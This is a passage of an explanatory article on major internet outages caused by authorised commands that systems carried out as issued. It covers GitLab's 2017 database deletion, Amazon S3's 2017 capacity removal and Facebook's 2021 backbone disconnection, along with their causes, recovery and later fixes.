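# Global infrastructure outages from faithfully executed operator commands

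## What counts as an outage from a faithfully executed command?

Some large internet outages begin when a running system carries out an instruction from an authorised person or program as given. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to wipe a copy of its database but wiped the original. On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, entered part of a command incorrectly and took too many servers out of S3, its file-storage service. On 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess capacity on Facebook's private network cut all the network's connections, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide.

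GitLab described its outage in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), AWS in *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), and Facebook in an engineering post published the day after its outage.

### Wish, command, execution, effect

An operator is a person or program authorised to change a running system. Each change involves four things: the result the operator wants, the command the operator issues, what the system executes, and the effect, which users may or may not notice. Normally these match so closely that nobody needs to distinguish them.

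A system executes a command faithfully when it does what the command, as issued, specified. This holds whether or not the command expressed what the operator wanted, and whether or not anyone foresaw the effect.

| | GitLab, January 2017 | Amazon S3, February 2017 | Facebook, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator wanted | To empty the data directory on the database copy | To remove a few servers from a subsystem that the billing process uses | To assess available network capacity |
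| Command issued | The right wipe, on the wrong machine | A removal command with one wrong input | Unpublished |
| What the system executed | Deletion of the original database's files | Removal of a larger set of servers | Disconnection of the whole network |
| Effect | GitLab.com went down and lost some six hours of database changes | S3 stopped serving requests in one region | Facebook's services became unreachable worldwide |

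At Amazon, an engineer following an established playbook entered a command that did not match what they intended, and the removal tool acted on the input it received.

In GitLab's case, the text of the command may have been exactly right, but the engineer ran it on the wrong machine. GitLab said the engineer was "errantly thinking" that the wipe was running on the copy. A command as issued therefore has to include its target, so the same text typed on another machine is a different command. By that definition, GitLab's server also did what its operator told it to do.

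A faithfully executed command can also have an unexpected effect. AWS had designed S3's subsystems to lose significant capacity with little or no harm to customers, so removing servers was routine. But this removal was so large that two subsystems needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests while they restarted.

Facebook's outage is included in this class partly by inference, because the company never published the command. It wrote that "a command was issued" and attributed the outage to the system that manages network capacity, but didn't make clear who or what sent the command. In *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the journalist David Geer took that system to be the sender, described the specific command and the bug as uncertain, and reported that a company spokesman had nothing further to share.

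What Facebook wrote fits two explanations. The command may have instructed the network to take links out of service, and the equipment complied. Or it may have been a harmless query that faulty software turned into a shutdown, in which case the command was not faithfully executed and the outage was an ordinary software failure. The first is more likely. Facebook said that a bug in its audit tool, which was meant to stop dangerous commands, let this one through. The tool would have had no reason to stop a harmless query, and Facebook mentioned no fault in the software that carried out the command. This is decent circumstantial evidence, but only the command itself could settle the question. Whether a person or a program sent it matters less, because a program with authority to change the network is also an operator.

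### The systems and what engineers do to them

Production is the live system that users depend on. Staging is a test system that resembles it, where engineers try out a change before it reaches users. The same command that would be a nuisance in staging can be a disaster in production.

Production databases often run on more than one server. The glossary of PostgreSQL, the database software GitLab used, defines the primary as the server that is the authoritative source of information. A replica holds a copy of some or all of the primary's data, which lets more users read the data at once and keeps it available if the primary fails. GitLab had one primary and one replica, which it called the secondary. Engineers sometimes wipe a replica as a normal step in repairing it, because they can refill it from the primary, but wiping the primary destroys the data the replica is supposed to copy.

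A management operation is a deliberate change to a running system. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), a study of failures in Google's networks, uses the term for work such as rolling out new control software, upgrading routers and replacing components. Google's staff document the steps of each operation, estimate how long it will take and assess its risk. If the risk is high, they first drain the affected services, which means sending users to other machines.

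Such work goes on all the time. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that regulates management operations in Google's data-centre networks. It reports that, over a year, a single cluster's network averaged a hardware repair every 35 minutes, an upgrade of the controlling software every two weeks, and an upgrade of the switches' software every four weeks. Amazon's removal of servers and the maintenance under way at Facebook were routine operations of this sort.

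Blast radius is how much of a system, and how many users, one action or failure can harm. Kang (2025), an architect at AWS, defines it as the maximum impact that a system failure might have. Engineers can therefore estimate it before an outage, though the actual damage may be smaller. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares limiting the blast radius to building a ship with watertight walls, which keep water from a breached hull inside one compartment. In a computer system, the equivalent of a compartment is a failure domain, a group of components that can fail together because they share, for instance, a power supply or the software that controls them.

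The three outages differed widely in reach. GitLab's wipe took down GitLab.com but did not affect customers who ran GitLab's software on their own machines. The S3 command affected one Amazon region, including other Amazon services there that depended on S3. Facebook's command affected data centres worldwide.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists' standard classification of errors compares what people did with what they intended. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as performing an action one did not intend, so that a correct plan is carried out wrongly. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason) illustrates the difference with an example from medicine. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who calculates a dose with the wrong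 formula and writes down the result correctly has made a mistake.

Amazon's wrong input looks like a slip, similar to the misplaced decimal point. AWS wrote that the input "was entered incorrectly", and the engineer meant to remove only a small number of servers, which both suggest a slip. AWS didn't explain how the error happened, though, so the engineer may have believed the wrong value was right, which would make it a mistake.

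GitLab's wipe fits what Norman called a mode error, a slip in which someone misreads the situation and does what would have been right in the situation they imagined. The name comes from text editors that treat the same keystrokes as text in one mode and as commands in another. Norman describes an experimental editor in which a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode would destroy the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. The editor worked perfectly, and the loss resembles the outages of 2017 on a smaller scale. In Norman's collection, more mode errors came from computers than from any other source.

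The GitLab engineer had also misdiagnosed the problem. The engineer wanted to wipe the replica because they suspected leftover files there were blocking the program that copies data from the primary. A colleague later explained that the program normally waits silently until the primary starts to send, so the wipe would have achieved nothing even on the right machine. It would also have done little harm there, since engineers had emptied the replica's directory earlier that evening.

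Govindan and colleagues describe a clearer example of a mistake, at Google. Operators wanted to test a network link for errors and correctly drained it first. But of Google's several kinds of drain, they picked one that only lowers a link's priority, so the link kept carrying live traffic, which the test intermittently dropped. The effects spread until the software reached a hidden limit on the number of tasks it could run at once, and the control system for the whole cluster's network failed. The system had applied the drain the operators asked for, but it was the wrong kind for the test. Govindan and colleagues remark that operators may not understand how these complicated settings behave.

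Facebook's error is hard to classify for the same reason that its command is. An engineer who meant to type the correct command but mistyped it made a slip, while one who chose a command without knowing what it would do made a mistake. If a program composed the command, the error may have been made by whoever wrote the program, perhaps long before the outage.

The machine receives only the command, which doesn't show whether it came from a slip, a mistake or a sound plan. Norman argued that a slip is discovered only when some monitoring process detects a discrepancy between the intention and the act. Unless somebody has recorded the intention in a form that software can check, the operator has to notice the discrepancy. GitLab's engineer noticed and stopped the wipe after a second or two, but around 300 GB of data was already gone. A mistake is even harder to notice at the time, because the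 act matches the intention and only the results reveal the error.

The damage an error causes is a poor measure of how bad the error was. Reason points out that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes mild embarrassment, while operating the wrong control contributed to the disaster at Chernobyl. He warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must come from a monumental blunder. Because of S3's design, customers probably wouldn't have noticed if a wrong input had removed only a few servers too many.

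### A failure outside the class: DynamoDB, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS had another large outage in Northern Virginia, the same region as the S3 outage. It started in DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services rely on, and lasted more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a hidden defect in automation.

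Other machines find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. One program, the Planner, keeps producing new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply those plans independently. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October one Enactor ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's regional entry, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another Enactor had finished applying the newest plan and was deleting plans many generations old, including the one that had just gone live. The deletion removed every address from the entry and left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, and people had to repair it by hand.

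The class is useful only if it requires a command that an operator chose for some purpose, so that the command can be compared with that purpose. AWS describes no such command in the events that emptied the entry, and operators intervened afterwards to repair it. The Enactors did run their code, and the clean-up deleted exactly the plan it had selected, but if that were enough, nearly every software bug would count as faithful execution.

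Outages are harder to classify when the operator is a program, as may have been the case at Facebook. A workable test is whether the program chose a command to accomplish a particular task or performed the service's own fixed upkeep, as the Enactors did. An AI agent that reads a request and decides which commands to run is an operator, and systems can execute its commands as faithfully as S3's removal tool executed the command it was given.

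Outages triggered by operators and by automation can lead to similar remedies, such as restraining how fast capacity can be removed. After the S3 outage, which an operator triggered, AWS changed its tool to remove capacity more slowly. After the DynamoDB outage, which automation triggered, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, a device that spreads traffic over many servers, can remove when automatic health checks fail.

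### Permission and obedience

These outages are worth studying as a class because authorised operators issued the commands and the systems carried them out correctly, but this did not prevent the harm. In the S3 outage, stricter identity checks would have admitted the same engineer, who was authorised to run the command, and a more reliable removal tool would have removed the same servers. At Facebook, strong protection against intruders lengthened the outage because it slowed the company's own engineers when they went to the data centres to make repairs.

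Access control determines who may give a command, and reliable execution ensures that it takes effect, but neither checks whether the command specifies what the operator wanted. A safeguard against that kind of error has to examine the command itself, limit what it can affect, or make its effects reversible. Facebook had a safeguard that examined commands, but on 4 October 2021 a bug kept it from stopping the command that caused that day's outage.

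## How did GitLab delete its own production database in 2017?

GitLab had no equivalent of Facebook's audit tool, so nothing checked the command that wiped its primary database. It relied on being able to restore deleted data, but most of its methods for doing so turned out not to work. GitLab's fullest account is its postmortem of 10 February 2017. Two earlier records survive: the notes its engineers kept in a public document as they worked, which a GitHub user saved as *Database Incident* (zph, 2017), and GitLab's first notice, published on 1 February (GitLab, 2017).

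### From spam to a broken replica

That day, an engineer was trying to reduce the load on the primary database, which handled every query. They were setting up several PostgreSQL servers in staging to test pgpool-II, a program that spreads queries across databases. Staging received a copy of production every night at 01:00 UTC, but the engineer wanted newer data for the test. At about 17:20 UTC, they manually took a snapshot, a frozen image of the production database's disk, and loaded it into staging.

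That evening the load on the production database rose until many users could not post comments. The engineers suspected spammers, who were creating many snippets (small pieces of shared text or code), and blocked their internet addresses. They also removed an account that 47,000 addresses were using to sign in, because someone was distributing files through it.

Part of the load came from GitLab itself. A troll had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, and whoever handled the report accidentally scheduled the employee's account for removal. That evening, a background job was faithfully executing that command, trying to delete the account and all its data. The employee wrote in GitLab's *Removal of users by spam should not hard delete* that the account behind the report was ten minutes old, and that all the employee's personal projects were gone. GitLab did not publish the job's share of the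 load, so outsiders cannot tell whether the database would have coped without it.

The load broke replication. PostgreSQL records every change in a log, and a replica stays current by copying and replaying that log. The primary keeps only a limited amount of the log, and on 31 January it discarded parts that the replica had not yet copied. The replica could have caught up from an archive of the old log, but GitLab kept none, so the engineers had to empty the replica and copy the whole database across again.

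Simon Riggs, a PostgreSQL developer whose company sold support for the software, wrote in EDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that the replica's lag of about 4 GB was sometimes normal and that restarting replication was probably unnecessary. But he was working from the first notice, which did not mention the discarded log. If the log was gone, as GitLab reported nine days later, waiting would not have helped.

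### The wipe

One of the engineers emptied the replica's data directory and started pg_basebackup, the PostgreSQL program that copies a database to a new replica. After a few tries, the engineers got an error that the primary had no free replication connections. They raised the limit from 3 to 32, but PostgreSQL then would not restart because a different setting allowed 8,000 simultaneous connections. That setting had caused no trouble for almost a year, but they cut it to 2,000 and the database started.

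pg_basebackup now reported no connection errors, but it displayed nothing. An engineer attached a tracing tool, which showed only that the program was waiting. According to Riggs, it was probably waiting for a checkpoint. Before copying anything, pg_basebackup requests a checkpoint from the primary, which then writes recent changes to its data files slowly enough not to overload the disks. This typically takes about four minutes with default settings, and pg_basebackup displays nothing during that time. GitLab said in its first notice that the wait could last ten minutes.

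The day after GitLab's postmortem appeared, Banck (2017), in *gitlab post-mortem*, proposed a PostgreSQL patch to fix the silence, and Hagander (2017) applied a version of it on 26 February. pg_basebackup now reports that it is waiting for a checkpoint when run in its detailed-output mode, which the GitLab engineers had been using.

According to the live notes, the engineer had planned to sign off at around 23:00 local time but stayed because replication had failed. They were in the Netherlands, an hour ahead of UTC, so it was nearly half past midnight at the time of the wipe. In *What it was like working for GitLab*, the engineer, Yorick Peterse, recalled "a long and stressful day".

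Suspecting leftover files, the engineer ran the deletion again, on the primary. The two machines were called db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, but the command prompt cut each name off at the first dot, so the displayed names differed by only one digit. GitLab's *Update PS1 across all hosts* describes a prompt that showed only the engineer's user name and "db1", in the same colours in staging and production.

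When the engineer stopped the deletion, only about 4.5 GB of the database remained. Riggs pointed out that engineers normally manage replication with scripts, and that a script could have checked whether it was running on a replica and stopped if it was not.

The engineer, who was not on call, immediately told colleagues in the company chat. Sid Sijbrandij, GitLab's chief executive, said in Increment's *The benefits of transparency* that the automatic alarms went off several minutes later.

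GitLab's two accounts differ slightly on times, all given here in UTC:

| Event | First notice, 1 February | Postmortem, 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Load from spam | 18:00 | About 19:00 |
| Replication fails | 22:00 | About 23:00 |
| Wipe of the primary | Stopped at 23:27 | About 23:30 |
| End of the period of lost data | 23:25 | 23:30 in one passage, midnight in another |
| GitLab.com back online | 18:14 the next day | About 18:00 the next day |

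None of this changes the order of events. 22:00 is the better-supported time for the replication failure, because the live notes record an automatic alert then and the engineer had meant to stop work at that hour. The midnight end of the lost period appears to be rounded, since little of the database was left to write to by 23:27.

### Four ways back

Sijbrandij asked whether the files could be undeleted, but the engineers thought they could not. A deleted file can sometimes be recovered while a running program still has it open, but PostgreSQL does not hold all its files open, and the engineers believed that Azure, the Microsoft cloud service they were using, had already cleared the space.

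The replica could not take over from the primary, because the engineers had already emptied it.

The engineers next checked the daily backup, which was supposed to export the database with a PostgreSQL program called pg_dump and upload the result to Amazon S3, but the storage area was empty. GitLab's database ran PostgreSQL 9.6, while the backup job used pg_dump 9.2, which stops with an error if the database is a newer major version. GitLab's installation package contained both versions and selected one based on the database files on the machine. The backup job ran on an application server, which had no database files, so the package defaulted to the older version.

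The backup job sent an email whenever it failed, but the receiving server rejected these emails because they lacked the authentication required under DMARC, a standard for detecting forged mail. Nobody had tried restoring a backup either. In the "5 Whys" analysis in its postmortem, GitLab attributed this to nobody being responsible for doing so. Peterse later wrote that the backups had not been working "for a long time".

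GitLab also used Azure disk snapshots for the servers that stored its code repositories, but had never enabled them for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough. Even with snapshots, recovery might have been slow. Restoring one within the same Azure storage account was usually fast, but moving it to another account could take hours or days, and had once taken GitLab more than a week.

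Only the snapshots made for staging remained. The automatic one was almost 24 hours old. The other was about six hours old, and it existed only because the engineer had happened to take it by hand that afternoon to get fresh data for the pgpool-II test.

### Were there five failed backups?

Many retellings say that all five of GitLab's backup systems failed. The number comes from the live notes, where the engineers wrote that out of five "backup/replication techniques", "none are working reliably or set up in the first place". The Register's *GitLab.com melts down after wrong directory deleted, backups fail* (2017) paraphrased this as "five out of five restore tools have failed", and GitLab repeated the original sentence in its first notice.

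In its postmortem, GitLab listed four procedures: the pg_dump exports, the staging snapshots, the Azure disk snapshots and replication. In its notes, GitLab referred to five but did not number them. The notes list the failing pg_dump program and the empty S3 storage as separate problems, which may explain the fifth, although both belong to the same backup.

"Failed" is also the wrong word for most of the four. Only the pg_dump export was a database backup that GitLab wrongly believed it had. It had never enabled Azure snapshots for its databases. Replication was meant to keep the site running if a server broke, and a healthy replica can copy a mistaken deletion made inside the database within moments. The staging snapshots worked as intended, and GitLab restored the site from one of them, though it had not designed them for disaster recovery. Even in its first notice, GitLab followed the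 sentence about five techniques with the news that it was restoring a six-hour-old backup.

GitLab's backups look only slightly better under the corrected count. Its one purpose-built database backup was missing, and without the engineer's manual snapshot the company would have lost nearly a day of changes.

### Eighteen hours of copying

The staging database was on cheap Azure disks in another region. Azure limited them to around 60 megabits per second and offered no way to move the data to faster storage, so the engineers mostly had to wait. GitLab said the copying took around 18 hours, the same as for the whole outage. That figure must be rough, since the notes show recovery work on the staging data starting at 00:36 and GitLab had the database running again by 17:00.

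The staging copy also lacked webhooks, the settings a project uses to notify other services of events automatically. GitLab removed them from staging so that tests would not send real notifications. The engineers recovered them by building a second database from the untouched snapshot and copying the webhooks across. They also increased all the database's ID counters by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the IDs of lost ones.

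GitLab broadcast the recovery on YouTube, where the audience peaked at around 5,000. Sijbrandij did not think the broadcast made the repair faster, though he said a PostgreSQL expert who joined the calls had really helped. The company later added live broadcasts to its instructions for major incidents.

The site returned about 18 hours after it went down. GitLab permanently lost the database changes made between 17:20 and the wipe, and estimated that this affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The Register's *GitLab.com successfully restores data from a staging server* (2017) reports an earlier count of about 4,979 comments and 707 users, but notes that the number of users was hard to establish from the logs.

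Code repositories and wikis survived because GitLab stored them separately, so it could recreate projects started after 17:20, but only in basic form, without their issues (bug reports and tasks) or merge requests (proposed code changes). During the recovery, a spokesperson told The Next Web that any loss would affect less than 1% of users and consist of "peripheral metadata". That description understated the loss for any team that had spent the evening writing bug reports.

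### The fixes

GitLab published a list of 15 tasks with the postmortem. To make the original error less likely, it planned to show production prompts in bold red and staging prompts in yellow, with enough of the host name to identify the machine and the environment. It also planned to improve its replication instructions and set a reasonable limit on connections. It chose not to block dangerous commands, arguing that quick recovery protects against more kinds of loss.

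Most of the other tasks therefore concerned recovery:

- snapshots of the production database every hour instead of every 24 hours
- Azure disk snapshots for the database servers
- monitoring that shows whether backups exist
- automated tests that restore the backups
- an investigation of continuous log archiving, which allows recovery to a chosen moment
- faster infrastructure for staging
- a named owner for data durability

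By 10 February the hourly snapshots were running, but GitLab was still considering Azure snapshots. Its newest pg_dump backup was three days old, because the backup job ran on a replica and engineers were still rebuilding the replicas. By 2019 GitLab had a log archive and a replica that it deliberately kept eight hours behind, as described in its *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019).

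GitLab still runs restore tests. In its current disaster-recovery policy, it describes a daily job that restores the production database onto a new server and runs queries to check the data. It also describes quarterly exercises in which staff rehearse a disaster and time each procedure. GitLab's *Database* handbook page sets a maximum of eight hours for recovery from a full backup.

GitLab has also changed its alerting. In 2017, the system sent emails only when a backup failed, so when those emails bounced, failed backups looked the same as successful ones. Under the procedure in GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups*, a successful restore test sends a signal to an outside monitoring service, which pages an engineer if the signals stop arriving.

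## How did a mistyped input take down Amazon S3 in 2017?

Four weeks after GitLab permanently lost some of its data, an engineer removed servers that Amazon S3 needed to find its customers' files. For several hours, customers could not reach what they had stored in AWS's Northern Virginia region, though AWS mentioned no lost data.

### What S3 stores and what depends on it

S3 (Simple Storage Service) stores objects. An object is any file, such as a photo or backup, plus details like its name and creation time. *In S3 simplicity is table stakes* (Warfield, 2025) lists four core requests: PUT stores an object, GET retrieves it, LIST shows which objects exist and DELETE removes one. Customers send these requests over the internet and never deal with the disks.

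In an earlier article, *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (Warfield, 2023), the same engineer explains that S3 splits objects into pieces, adds spare pieces in case disks fail, and puts different objects on different sets of disks. One customer's objects can be spread across a vast number of disks, so S3 needs a record of where everything is.

The index subsystem keeps that record, which holds the location and descriptive details of every object in a region. All four kinds of request need this subsystem. The placement subsystem allocates storage for new objects, so only PUT requests need it. Choosing a good location is hard because a hard disk can do only about 120 random reads or writes a second, and S3 cannot predict how often customers will want a new object.

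Placement works only while the index is working. AWS did not explain why, but a new object would be useless if S3 could not record its location.

*AWS S3 Outage Likely Caused by Internal Network Issue* (Xu, 2017), an analysis for the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes three ways that websites depend on S3. Some sites keep all their pages there and go down when it does. Others keep only images or similar files there, so their pages load without them. Still others use S3 for something essential, such as customer records, and may fail completely even though their pages are stored elsewhere.

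Northern Virginia was a bad place to lose S3. It was Amazon's oldest region and offered 84 of the 86 AWS services, more than any other, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lights out at Amazon* (2017).

### The command

On 28 February, the S3 team was investigating why the billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, a team member following a playbook (a written procedure for a known task) ran the removal command meant for a subsystem that billing used, but entered one input incorrectly.

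The extra servers belonged to the index and placement subsystems, which the engineer was not trying to change. Unless the subsystems shared machines, the wrong input therefore did more than remove too many servers from the intended one. The input may have been a wrong name or a pattern that matched too much, but AWS published neither it nor the command. AWS also did not say how many servers the engineer meant to remove, how many the tool removed, or whether the tool asked for confirmation.

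The word "typo" came from the press. King (2017), in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, used it to paraphrase Amazon's explanation. NPR (2017) also used it but noted that Amazon had not said what the engineer mistyped. Justin Garrison, a former Amazon employee, gave one of the more colourful later accounts in a podcast at the end of 2025, describing ancient scripts and an engineer with a cup of office coffee, but he also said he had no special insight into the outage.

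### Why S3 had to restart

The loss of so many servers forced the index and placement subsystems to restart completely. AWS did not say why the engineers could not simply put the missing servers back.

The way the index stores its entries probably explains part of the outage. In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the S3 engineer Seth Markle says that S3 keeps copies of each entry on several servers, and that a read or write has to reach a majority of them. With three copies, for example, the index can work without one server, but if two are missing it can no longer determine which value is the latest.

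That makes large removals disproportionately harmful. If every entry had three copies on randomly chosen servers, and an engineer removed a fraction *f* of all servers, the share of entries that lost most of their copies would be 3*f*² − 2*f*³. Removing a tenth of the servers would disable about 3% of entries, while removing half would disable half of them. These numbers are illustrative because AWS has not published the real ones. Markle was describing S3 as it worked before a 2020 redesign and did not mention the 2017 outage, so applying that description to the outage is an inference. The loss of majorities would explain why many requests failed, but not why both subsystems had to restart from scratch.

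Xu's external monitoring found S3 completely unreachable from 9:40, three minutes after the command. Because the test connections failed altogether, Xu first suspected an internal network problem. Rash (2017), in *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash*, guessed that the cause was a router fault. AWS published the actual cause on 2 March, two days after the outage.

### Four hours and 17 minutes

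| Pacific time | Event | Time since the command |
|---|---|---|
| 9:37 AM | The command removes too many servers | 0 |
| 11:37 AM | AWS can update its status dashboard again | 2 h |
| 12:26 PM | The index has enough capacity to start serving GET, LIST and DELETE requests | 2 h 49 min |
| 1:18 PM | The index has fully recovered, and GET, LIST and DELETE work normally | 3 h 41 min |
| 1:54 PM | Placement has recovered, and PUT works normally | 4 h 17 min |

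The placement subsystem depended on the index and could not begin to recover until the index was working. Customers could therefore read existing files well before they could reliably store new ones. Placement finished recovering 36 minutes after the index, so most of the outage was spent waiting for the index.

Press accounts give different durations, partly because they use different end points. Xu counts roughly three hours, until S3 became reachable again at 12:36, while the usual figure of four hours runs until writes recovered. King's "nearly six-hour" span is a mistake, since the same article gives the start and end times shown in the table.

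According to AWS, the restart took longer than expected because the company had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. Engineers also had to run safety checks on the index's data before relying on it.

Amazon designed the original S3 system for tens of billions of objects, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). By 2013 the company was reporting more than two trillion, as Make Tech Easier recounts. Warfield, who joined in 2017, remembers S3 having "just crossed a trillion objects" that year, but the 2013 figure is better evidence because it was published at the time.

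Amazon had already been through a long S3 restart in July 2008, when corrupted messages spread between the servers. All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008) traced the fault to a single wrong bit. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge reported that engineers stopped all communication between the servers, cleared the system's state and started again. They had shut everything down by 11:05 AM but did not restore internal communication until 2:20 PM, after which they began to reactivate the parts that handled requests. Amazon said afterwards that it had significantly reduced the time a full restart would take. But by 2017 nobody had tried a full restart of the index in a large region at close to its 2017 size. GitLab had similarly never tried to restore its backups.

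### Other services and the status dashboard

Several AWS services stopped working properly because they kept data in S3. Customers could not launch new virtual servers on EC2, Amazon's service for renting computing power. Virtual disks failed when they needed data from a snapshot held in S3, and Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, was also affected. DCD (2017), a data centre trade publication, counted 33 affected AWS services, nine of them completely disrupted.

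Those nine included Auto Scaling, which adds servers when demand rises, and CloudFormation, which sets up whole systems from a template. Customers in Northern Virginia therefore lost some of the tools they might have used to build a replacement there. Some services had a backlog to work through after S3 recovered, and DCD reported performance problems until 6 PM.

In Xu's measurements, the online-course company Coursera recovered at the same moment as S3. The outage also broke smartphone apps, lightbulbs and Nest security cameras, according to The Register's *Amazon S3-izure cause* (2017). The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies listed dozens of affected companies, including GitLab.

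The monitoring company Apica found that 54 of the internet's top 100 retailers slowed by at least 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by NPR. Three others went offline entirely, according to The Washington Times (2017). Amazon's own shop was largely unaffected because it ran on servers in several regions. Other companies could have done the same, but they would have needed to keep extra copies of their data and systems.

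AWS had not taken that precaution with its status dashboard, the web page where customers check whether its services are working. Staff updated the page through a console that depended on S3, so for the first two hours they could not change the status of individual services, and the page showed those services as running normally. In the *Amazon S3 down* (2017) thread on the Outages mailing list, one engineer confirmed a complete S3 outage and noted that the status page was still green. AWS instead posted updates on Twitter and in a banner across the top of the dashboard.

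### What did the outage cost?

The loss figures in the press come from Cyence, a startup that modelled the economic effects of cyber risk. It estimated that S&P 500 companies lost $150 million and that US financial services companies lost $160 million. It gave both figures to Axios (2017) and Data Center Knowledge, but neither outlet explained how Cyence had calculated them.

Reporters soon combined the two estimates. Business Insider's *The massive AWS outage* gave the S&P 500 loss as "$150 million to $160 million". Data Center Knowledge did the same in *AWS Outage that Broke the Internet Caused by Mistyped Command*, then published a correction. The article still put total losses at "hundreds of millions of dollars", and The Register gave a similar figure without citing a source.

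The two estimates add up to $310 million, but this total counts some losses twice because many large financial companies are also in the S&P 500. Neither estimate covers the many smaller businesses outside finance that used S3. Without knowing Cyence's method, we can only treat the figures as one company's rough estimate of part of the cost.

### The fixes

AWS concluded that its tool had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It slowed the tool down, which gives engineers more time to notice an error, and added a check that blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Because the check applies to every subsystem, it should protect the index even when an engineer is trying to change something else.

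AWS wrote that the changes would prevent a wrong input from causing a similar event. That is plausible for an error of this size if the minimums are right, but AWS published neither the minimums nor the new speed of removal. A smaller unintended removal could still go through, because the tool checks how much capacity is left and cannot tell which servers the engineer meant to remove, though S3 should be able to absorb such a loss.

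The company also began auditing its other operational tools for similar checks. To shorten recovery, it brought forward work planned for later in 2017 to split the index into more cells, small partitions that engineers can restart and test separately. It also changed the dashboard's console to run across several regions.

AWS's list of major incidents includes no other S3 disruption between the 2017 outage and July 2024. This is weak evidence that the fixes worked, because outages on this scale were already rare.

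Later descriptions of S3 suggest that Amazon extended the same approach. AWS's *Architecting for high availability on Amazon S3*, based on a December 2020 talk, describes operator tools that work out inputs automatically where they can, which leaves fewer for a person to get wrong. The tools also run safety checks and have only the permissions the task requires.

Amazon now limits its automation in a similar way. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Markle's colleague James Bornholt describes software that detects failing hard disks and takes them out of service. Each removal needs approval from a central limiter, which blocks it if the software has already removed too many disks.

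## How did a maintenance command disconnect Facebook in 2021?

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres. Facebook's audit tool had a safety check, like the one Amazon added to its removal tool after the S3 outage, but a bug let the command through. Facebook was down for about six hours, partly because the engineers who had to repair the network could not access it.

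### The backbone, DNS and BGP

Facebook's large data centres store its data and do most of the computing. Smaller facilities connect the company to the rest of the internet. A private network called the backbone joins them all over tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. When someone opens the Facebook app, the request goes to the nearest small facility and crosses the backbone to a large data centre, which sends the data back. Without the backbone, the small facility can receive the request but cannot fetch the data.

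The phone first needs Facebook's address, which it gets through DNS, the Domain Name System. It asks a resolver, a server that looks up names and is often run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver gets the address from the domain owner's authoritative name servers and keeps a copy for as long as the owner allows. Facebook allowed one to five minutes, according to Verisign's *Observations on Resolver Behavior During DNS Outages*. Facebook's authoritative name servers were in the small facilities.

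The resolver also needs a route to those name servers. The internet is made up of separate networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws an announcement, routers elsewhere stop sending traffic to those addresses by that route, even if the servers there are working.

### The command and the audit tool

Facebook's engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router. During one of these routine jobs, they ran the command that disconnected Facebook.

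The title of a later company talk suggests that the command drained every router on Facebook's backbone at once. Draining a router moves its traffic elsewhere. The programme for the engineering conference @Scale (2022) lists "How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously", a talk by Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, who wrote the company's account of the outage. Richard (2022), a colleague, gave a talk with the same title that October and in its abstract blamed "configuration changes from commands issued as part of routine infrastructure maintenance".

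The title and abstract suggest that the routers received real instructions to drain and carried them out, which makes a harmless query less likely. Someone may have requested too many drains, or faulty software may have turned a narrower request into a global one. Tinka (2021), writing earlier in *Facebook post-mortems*, the day after Facebook's account appeared, guessed that the command was "innocent enough", perhaps a batch of smaller commands checking ports and bandwidth, and that a bug made it do something else.

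Facebook revealed even less about the audit tool, leaving out what it checked, what the bug was and how long the bug had been there. The tool may have wrongly classified the command as safe, or flagged it as dangerous but failed to block it. These faults would need different fixes, so other companies can learn little from this part of the account.

Fred Cohen, a security consultant quoted by Communications of the ACM, called Facebook negligent for letting a single act have such consequences. He argued that all tools have bugs, so a company needs more than one barrier. His criticism of the design is fair, and Google has also found bugs in its own checks. Subraveti's 2025 slides, *Backbone Change Management*, describe two barriers on a large backbone without naming its owner. One limits how many operations can run at once within a group of devices, and the other uses simulation to check whether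 the remaining network could carry the traffic. Either should reject a plan to drain every router, if the command has to pass through it.

### Why the name servers became unreachable

Facebook had programmed its name servers to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they could not reach the data centres. With the backbone down, none of them could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their announcements. The name servers were still running, but resolvers had no route to them.

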